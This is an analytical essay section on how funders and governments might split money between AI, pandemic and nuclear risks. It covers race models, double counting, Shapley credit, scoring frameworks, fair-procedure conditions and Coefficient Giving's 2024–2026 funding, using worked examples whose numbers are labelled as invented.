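Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models such a race and concludes that a larger catastrophe would not slow it down. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Two states can each deploy a powerful AI system, and the first to do so wins a prize worth 10. Deployment by either state carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each state 100, an expected cost of 20 each.

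A state that expects its rival to deploy ends up with 10 − 20 = −10 if it goes first and −20 if it waits, so it goes first. If the catastrophe would cost 200 instead of 100, the results are −30 and −40, and it still goes first. The cost of the catastrophe is the same either way, so it cancels out.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the example, the region covers any prize below 20. If the loss from the catastrophe rises to 200, the region covers any prize below 40, so a worse catastrophe widens it.

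Tan also discusses a more hopeful 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. That condition holds in the example too, where the harm is 20 and the advantage is 10. A state that trusts its rival to wait gets 0 by waiting and −10 by deploying, so it waits. Tan attributes the difference in results to timing, since the 2025 model covers the choice to enter a race and Tan's covers a race already under way. In the example, the outcome depends on whether each state believes the other will hold back.

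Both models are theoretical, and the cancellation in Tan's depends on the strong assumptions that the state that comes second gets almost nothing and that the danger is the same whoever deploys first. A government that thought its own system more dangerous than its rival's would have a reason to wait. Tan also expects that smaller AI disasters would not deter governments, because the prize would still be there. But a disaster that frightened both governments might convince each that the other would stop.

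Tan proposes liability that falls only on the state or company that deploys, and agreements to share the prize. In the example, a penalty of more than 10 for going first, or an equal split of the prize, would remove the reason to race. Negotiating either measure would be work on relations between states, but its main benefit would be a lower risk from AI.

### A budget line for geopolitical conflict

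If great-power war matters mainly as a risk factor for other catastrophes, as Ord thinks, the value of work to prevent it is the reduction in the chance of war multiplied by how much a war would raise the chance of each of those catastrophes. The numbers in the table are invented and based on a 30% chance of a great-power war this century and a diplomatic programme that cuts it to 27%.

| Catastrophe | Chance if there is a war | Chance if there is no war | Overall chance | Basis points removed by the programme |
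|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 27 |
| AI | 3% | 2% | 2.3% | 3 |
| Pandemic | 2% | 1.5% | 1.65% | 1.5 |

The programme removes 31.5 basis points of risk in total, most of it nuclear. The overall chances of the three catastrophes add up to 7.65%, which already includes catastrophes that follow a war. Adding a fourth row for great-power war, with its 4.5% chance of leading to one of the three, would raise the total to 12.15% and count those cases twice. The 4.5% also overstates the effect of war. Without any war, the total would fall by only 3.15 points, because some of the AI disasters and pandemics would have happened anyway.

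If the fourth row counts only the risk that the other rows leave out, it contains almost none. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people, well below the forecasting tournament's 10% threshold for a catastrophe. A funder who divided money in proportion to the risk in each row would give almost nothing to diplomacy, even though the programme in the table might be the best available.

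A race to build AI can damage relations between states, which can in turn speed up the race. An estimate of AI risk based on calm relations is too low if diplomacy fails, while one based on a race already includes much of the danger that diplomacy could reduce.

Organising the budget by programme is easier. Each programme gets a row, each final catastrophe gets a column, and the analyst estimates how much the programme lowers the probability in every column. A military hotline is then credited with preventing both nuclear wars and AI accidents, and nobody has to classify it as nuclear or geopolitical. This removes the double counting, but someone still has to estimate how much a war would change the probability of other catastrophes, and no data exist for that.

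### Credit for shared measures

Tabarrok lists measures such as testing sewage for new viruses, preparing libraries of vaccines, and planning in advance for trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He argues that AI makes them more urgent. They work against a virus whether it comes from an animal, a laboratory or an attacker using a chatbot, so a funder has to decide how much of their benefit to count as AI safety.

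For a rough estimate, suppose a sewage monitoring programme would prevent a tenth of the deaths in every epidemic. Fan and colleagues' influenza curve implies that it would prevent 72,000 expected deaths a year. GovAI's estimate of how much AI could help lone attackers implies 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, of which the programme would prevent 1,200. AI therefore raises the programme's value by less than 2%. On these numbers Tabarrok is right about the direction of the effect, but almost all of the programme's value comes from preventing deaths from natural influenza.

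The calculation is different if AI helps someone make a virus far deadlier than influenza. The biology experts in the tournament put the chance of extinction by an engineered pathogen at 1% by 2100, which is about a million expected deaths a year. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that general preparedness would remove only 1% of that kind of risk. The programme would then prevent another 10,000 expected deaths a year, much less than its benefit against influenza.

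When two programmes prevent some of the same deaths, adding up their separate effects counts those deaths twice. Suppose AI companies could halve the 12,000 extra deaths by making their models refuse dangerous requests. That would prevent 6,000 deaths on its own, and the sewage programme would prevent 1,200 on its own, for a total of 7,200. Together they would prevent only 6,600, because the sewage programme would have half as many AI-assisted attacks to work on. The Shapley value averages each programme's added effect over the two orders in which they could be introduced, which gives 5,700 deaths prevented for the companies and 900 for the sewage programme.

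Those shares divide credit fairly, but they should not guide spending decisions. A funder who expects the companies to act anyway should count only the 600 additional deaths that the sewage programme would prevent, or 1,200 if the companies are unlikely to act. In both cases, the funder should also count the programme's full benefit against natural epidemics.

Shared measures can also lower costs. Martin and Pindyck assume separate costs of 2% of consumption for averting severe pandemics and 3% for averting bioterrorism, although both programmes include the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. At η = 4, averting bioterrorism was not worth 3%, but it would be if sharing vaccine factories cut the extra cost to less than about 1.9%. Their model can also treat one policy that reduces several catastrophes as a single option, with one cost and the sum of the benefits.

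Elga and colleagues suggest that advisers present decision-makers with several complete budgets, each with an estimate of the total risk that would remain, instead of a list of separate programmes with a cost for each. The estimates would account for shared benefits, shared costs and overlapping credit, so the funder would not have to correct for them afterwards. However, ten programmes that a funder can accept or reject make 1,024 possible budgets, so advisers would have to choose a handful to estimate, and the best one might not be among them.

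## Scoring methods, fair procedure and who decides

Elga and colleagues want advisers to prepare complete budgets, but someone still has to choose between them, and that person may care about things that no estimate of risk includes. Health systems have the same problem with the QALY, which may also leave out things that decision-makers care about. NICE's committees can depart from a cost-effectiveness ratio if they give reasons. Other health systems score treatments on several criteria, or ask a panel to compare possible changes to a budget. These methods need less data than a cost-effectiveness ratio, which makes them tempting for catastrophic risks.

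### Scores and weights

In multi-criteria decision analysis, a committee agrees on a list of criteria, scores every option on each one and gives each criterion a weight. It ranks the options by the weighted sum of their scores, then changes the weights to see whether the ranking holds.

Thailand used a version of this in 2009–10 to decide which treatments to add to its public health insurance, as Youngkong and colleagues described in 2012. Doctors, patients and other groups nominated 17 treatments. A panel scored them on the number of people affected, the severity of the disease, how well the treatment works, variation in medical practice, the cost to households and fairness, and used the scores only to narrow the list to nine. Researchers then estimated the cost-effectiveness of those nine and their effect on the budget, and officials discussed the results before choosing which to cover.

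The next table scores three programmes out of 10. The scores are invented.

| Programme | Size of the risk | Chance that the programme works | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Sewage monitoring for pandemics | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Nuclear arms control | 7 | 3 | 8 |

Each programme can come first, depending on the weights.

| Weights | AI | Pandemic | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
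| Equal | 5.67 | **6.33** | 6.00 |
| 60% on size, 20% on each of the others | **7.00** | 6.60 | 6.40 |
| 50% on the chance of working, 25% on each of the others | 4.75 | **6.75** | 5.25 |
| 50% on neglectedness, 25% on each of the others | 5.75 | 5.75 | **6.50** |
| Equal, with "chance of extinction" as a fourth criterion | **6.75** | 6.00 | 5.50 |

The last row adds a criterion for extinction, with scores of 10 for AI, 5 for pandemics and 4 for nuclear war, which moves AI from last place to first. A committee that thinks an AI catastrophe is likely will give AI a high score for both size and extinction, so the same belief counts twice. If the two criteria share one weight, pandemics lead narrowly again, with 6.00 against 5.83 for AI and 5.50 for nuclear war. Committees can check for such overlaps, but for catastrophic risks most criteria depend on the same few forecasts.

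How a criterion is defined matters as much as its weight. Arms control scores 8 for neglectedness only if spending on deterrence doesn't count. If it does count and the score falls to zero, arms control's total under equal weights drops from 6.00 to 3.33.

A worse flaw of adding scores is that a programme with no chance of working can get the highest total. If it were aimed at an enormous risk that everyone else ignores, it would score 10 for the size of the risk, 0 for its chance of working and 10 for neglect. Under equal weights its total would be 6.67, higher than any of the three real candidates. Such a programme is worth nothing however large the risk, so these criteria should be multiplied.

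### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists who compare causes often use a framework that does multiply. It is meant to replace the usual way of choosing, which Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes as a matter of familiarity, emotional connection or recent events. The informal version asks how big a problem is, whether anyone can make progress on it and how much work others are already doing. In the exact version, each factor is a ratio:

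- importance = benefit ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves benefit ÷ extra dollar, the marginal benefit the funder wants. The table shows this calculation for the invented $10 billion example, at the split where the last dollar spent on each of the three risks does equal good.

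| Risk | Importance: basis points removed by solving 1% of what remains | Tractability: percentage solved by 1% more money | Neglectedness: percentage increase from another $1 billion | Product: basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.831 | 0.186 | 26.9 | 4.2 |
| Pandemic | 0.208 | 0.879 | 22.8 | 4.2 |
| Nuclear war | 0.415 | 0.186 | 53.8 | 4.2 |

AI is the most important, pandemics are the most tractable and nuclear war is the most neglected, yet the next dollar does the same amount of good in each. Considering only one of these factors would mislead the funder.

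The multiplication works only if all three ratios describe the same problem at the same level of spending. Tractability is the elasticity in Jones's formula, and it usually changes as spending grows. It stays constant only under particular returns curves, such as one in which every doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem. Someone who rates tractability on a general impression probably already allows for how crowded the field is, and then counts crowding again under neglectedness. A risk on which nobody has spent anything is also a problem, because the first dollar is an infinite percentage increase.

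How broadly to define a problem is also a choice. Tests for cheating by AI models get far less money than AI safety as a whole, so they look more neglected. But they also cover a smaller share of the danger, which cancels the advantage if the funder multiplies the factors carefully. A funder who scores each factor out of 10 can easily forget to lower the score for importance, and then any cause looks better when it is defined more narrowly.

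*Evaluation Frameworks* calls the three factors a useful guide but argues that they do not match the choice a funder faces. In *tlevin's quick takes*, a contributor to a forum for effective altruists goes further and calls neglectedness, with deliberate exaggeration, a disaster for the movement. He suggests looking directly at importance and tractability at the current margin, and using neglectedness only to scan long lists of possible causes. That seems right, because neglectedness is an easily obtained clue about marginal returns, and a funder who can estimate those returns no longer needs it.

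### What a risk register ranks

Governments that publish rankings of national risks mostly measure only the size of each risk. The 2025 edition of Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, rates nearly 90 risks by likelihood and by the impact of a reasonable worst case, each in five bands. A pandemic is in the top band for impact and the second-highest for likelihood, a chance of 5% to 25%. The register also lists a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that makes other dangers worse over a long period, and covered it in a separate analysis in July 2025.

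The bands suit emergency planners, who need to know what to prepare for, but they are too coarse for comparing catastrophes. The top band for deaths starts at about 1,000, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people in Britain and one that kills 20 million can fall in the same square of the grid.

Even an exact ranking of risks would not show which spending should come first, because the register doesn't include estimates of how much another £1 million would reduce each risk. In the $10 billion example, AI is twice as large a risk as a pandemic but gets less money. A minister who funded risks in the order of the register would spend heavily on the highest-ranked ones, whether or not more money could still reduce them.

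### Comparing changes to an existing budget

Programme budgeting and marginal analysis starts from what an organisation already spends:

1. Managers list current spending by programme.
2. A panel of managers, clinicians and sometimes patients agrees on the criteria for a good use of money.
3. Each programme describes what it would do with a little more money and what it would cut first if it had less.
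4. The panel moves money wherever it judges the gain to be larger than the loss.

The health authority in Vancouver used this method to close a gap of about C$4.7 million in its 2010–11 budget. Its executives approved 44 cuts worth about C$4.9 million a year. Hospitals and clinics could name their least valuable activities without anyone calculating a cost per QALY.

This may be the health method that a foundation could copy most easily, because it compares specific grants instead of whole risks. AI safety staff would name the grants they would drop if they lost a tenth of their budget, and biosecurity staff would say how they would use the money. The obstacle is step 4, because a foundation's panel would be comparing two guesses, whereas a hospital panel compares services it has seen working. Each team also has reason to make its own grants sound indispensable. Governments have a further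 difficulty because nuclear diplomacy, disease surveillance and AI research usually belong to different departments, and only the cabinet or the treasury can move money between them.

### Ranking research questions

Much of the spending on AI safety and resilient foods pays for research, and health funders have a separate method for setting research priorities. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed it in the 2000s. Managers set the context, such as deaths of children under five over the next ten years. Experts then propose research questions and judge each one on five criteria: whether research can answer it, whether the result would lead to an effective intervention, whether a health system could deliver that intervention, how much disease it could prevent and whether it would help the worst off. They answer yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), and leave blank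 anything they do not know. If five experts out of ten say yes, two are undecided and three say no, the question scores 0.6 on that criterion. Other people, such as parents or officials, can set the weights of the criteria.

In 2011, Rudan and colleagues published research priorities for childhood pneumonia. Forty-five researchers suggested more than 500 ideas, which the organisers merged into 158 questions. Most of the top priorities for the short and medium term were about health services, such as why families do not seek care, rather than new vaccines or drugs.

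An AI safety funder could run the same exercise in a few months, with a panel like the one in the 2026 Delphi study. It would show which research questions specialists agree on and, where they disagree, whether they doubt that a question can be answered or that the answer would help. But experts scoring disease prevention can rely on known numbers of deaths, while AI safety experts would have to guess how much an answer would reduce the chance of catastrophe. Experts also tend to propose questions in their own fields, and the method measures agreement, not accuracy. The method would be less useful for choosing between risks, because few people know enough about both neural networks and nuclear strategy to score questions on both.

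### Four conditions for a fair decision

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, started in 1997 from the observation that reasonable people disagree about how to ration health care and no formula will bring them together. They asked what would make a refusal acceptable to a patient who loses out, and proposed four conditions:

- **Publicity.** The decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone.
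- **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the question.
- **Appeal.** People can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers revise it if new evidence or arguments deserve it.
- **Enforcement.** Someone makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

NICE's handling of drugs for Alzheimer's disease tested all four. In 2006 it restricted three drugs to patients in the moderate stage because it judged them not cost-effective for milder cases. Eisai, the company behind one of the drugs, wanted to test the economic model, but NICE would give it only a version that could not be run with different inputs. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2008 that this was unfair, establishing that a company affected by a model must be able to run it, and NICE had to release the working model. In 2011 NICE extended the drugs to people with mild disease, but new evidence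 had arrived by then, so the court case may not have changed the outcome.

Two of the conditions are hard to meet for catastrophic risks. Publishing every reason for a decision about engineered pathogens could be dangerous, and military plans are secret for similar reasons. A public body could partly meet this condition by publishing its method and showing the full argument to outsiders with security clearance. Appeals are harder to arrange. A patient who is refused a drug knows it and has a company or charity to speak for them, but nobody can identify in advance the people who would die in a pandemic that better monitoring might have stopped.

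### How funders divide the money in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest private funder in this field. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through a foundation with no staff of its own, according to an interview with Tuna from Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy.

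Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains how it approaches its largest funding splits, which are between four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The case against splitting money between them is that a donor who knew which was right should give everything to it, and that a charity, unlike an investor, need not diversify to avoid bankruptcy. Coefficient Giving replies that nobody knows which is right and that more data would not help. For example, work on factory farming may be far more cost-effective than global health if animal suffering matters even a little, but is worthless if it doesn't matter at all. Coefficient Giving therefore divides money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, without converting them to a common unit. It has no precise formula, and it accepts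 that the result will not be the best by any single standard. Rethink Priorities' fund, by contrast, puts numbers on its worldviews and publishes them.

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

The figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Funding for global health is growing at a similar pace. Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) puts the total for GiveWell's recommended charities and programmes at $4.5 billion over three years, $1 billion of it in 2026. Global health and AI are therefore receiving sums of the same order of magnitude this year.

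AI received more than five times as much funding as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. Worldview diversification cannot explain that ratio, because AI, pandemics and nuclear war all fall under the same worldview, in which people broadly agree on what counts as a good result. Of the main arguments for diversifying, only diminishing returns also applies within a single worldview, and using it requires estimates of what the next dollar would achieve.

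In practice, the number of people available to investigate grants probably also affects how money is split between fields. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its growth. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that grants in the field come from proposals, renewals and new organisations that staff help to create, and that when a grantmaker is missing, the money usually waits another year. Money may therefore go to the fields where a funder has already hired good investigators.

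Coefficient Giving also decides faster than a health system. A typical grant now needs the approval of one person besides the main investigator, and it approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, delay does more harm than it does for most drugs, and a foundation spending private money owes the public less explanation than a tax-funded service does. But the process would not meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions. Coefficient Giving publishes its general reasoning, but, according to a reply in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, it now features only selected grants and recommends an outside database for the rest. Outsiders can criticise a decision, but nobody can compel the funder to reconsider it.

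Concentrated funding adds to the problem. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* raises the concern that when one funder with one way of thinking holds much of the money, a single mistake in method can spread through a whole field. Smaller schemes offer some protection. On Lightcone Commons, a platform that finished its first round in 2026, funders rely on evaluators they trust and share the cost of projects, but each controls its own money. In nuclear policy, the problem is instead the loss of a large funder. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the field's largest private funders, wound down its nuclear grants in the early 2020s, and no donor of comparable size has replaced it.

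### Money from AI companies

Some of the money for AI safety comes from people who grew rich on AI, and that proportion is about to grow. Anthropic has gone public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement behind much of this funding is too close to the companies, and wants others to take the lead. A funder whose wealth rises with Anthropic's share price has a reason to prefer research that makes AI products safer to sell over campaigns to stop companies from building them.

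The second danger is a crash in the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's model, and thought it was too low if anything. Another suggested that a crash might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. That argument does not extend to other risks. The same donors fund biosecurity, and a fall in share prices does not make a pandemic less likely.

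Coefficient Giving answered part of the criticism on 22 October 2026. It sometimes invests in companies that do safety work, and its standard practice will now be to give any shares it receives from AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, keeping no financial interest in the companies it backs this way. According to the charity's announcement, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), this is meant to keep the funder's work on AI policy credibly independent. Defenders can also point to Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's agents while relying on a Coefficient Giving grant.

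The policy removes one conflict of interest, but it doesn't cover shares that donors already own or researchers who hope for a gift from the staff of the companies they study. In a partial precedent from health care, NICE has charged drug companies for appraisals since 2019 but doesn't let them pick the committee. AI donors could similarly give to a pool and let an outside panel decide who gets the money.

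### What present voters would accept

Governments spend other people's money, so they are less free than foundations to act on a view that most people reject. Shulman and Thornley therefore object to counting unborn people in the tests that governments use. A government that treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to buy tiny reductions in existential risk, and most of its citizens would stop supporting it. Shulman and Thornley object to such a policy on moral as well as practical grounds. Cost-benefit analysis, they argue, asks citizens for little more than they would pay in their own interest. American agencies have had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration, and courts have struck down rules that ignored its results. Courts can therefore enforce the test on regulations, but this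 would not make Congress fund a programme that passes it.

The choice between the two policies changes how money is split between the risks. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5%, far above his 0.1% for an existential catastrophe caused by one. Arms control therefore does well at saving people now alive but much less well at preventing extinction. With the same total budget, the longtermist government would move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley expect this to reduce existential risk only slightly because the best AI and pandemic programmes would already be funded, but that holds only if returns fall steeply.

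Citizens may also be willing to pay for things that do not benefit them. Shulman and Thornley would count this altruistic willingness to pay. As a precedent, they cite the US Department of Justice, which counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American would give $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, which they think is enough for extensive refuges.

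It is hard to know what people would pay. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were prompted to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley take this as a sign that longtermists could persuade the public. It also shows that answers depend heavily on wording, so a government that set its budget from such surveys would give much power to whoever wrote the questions.
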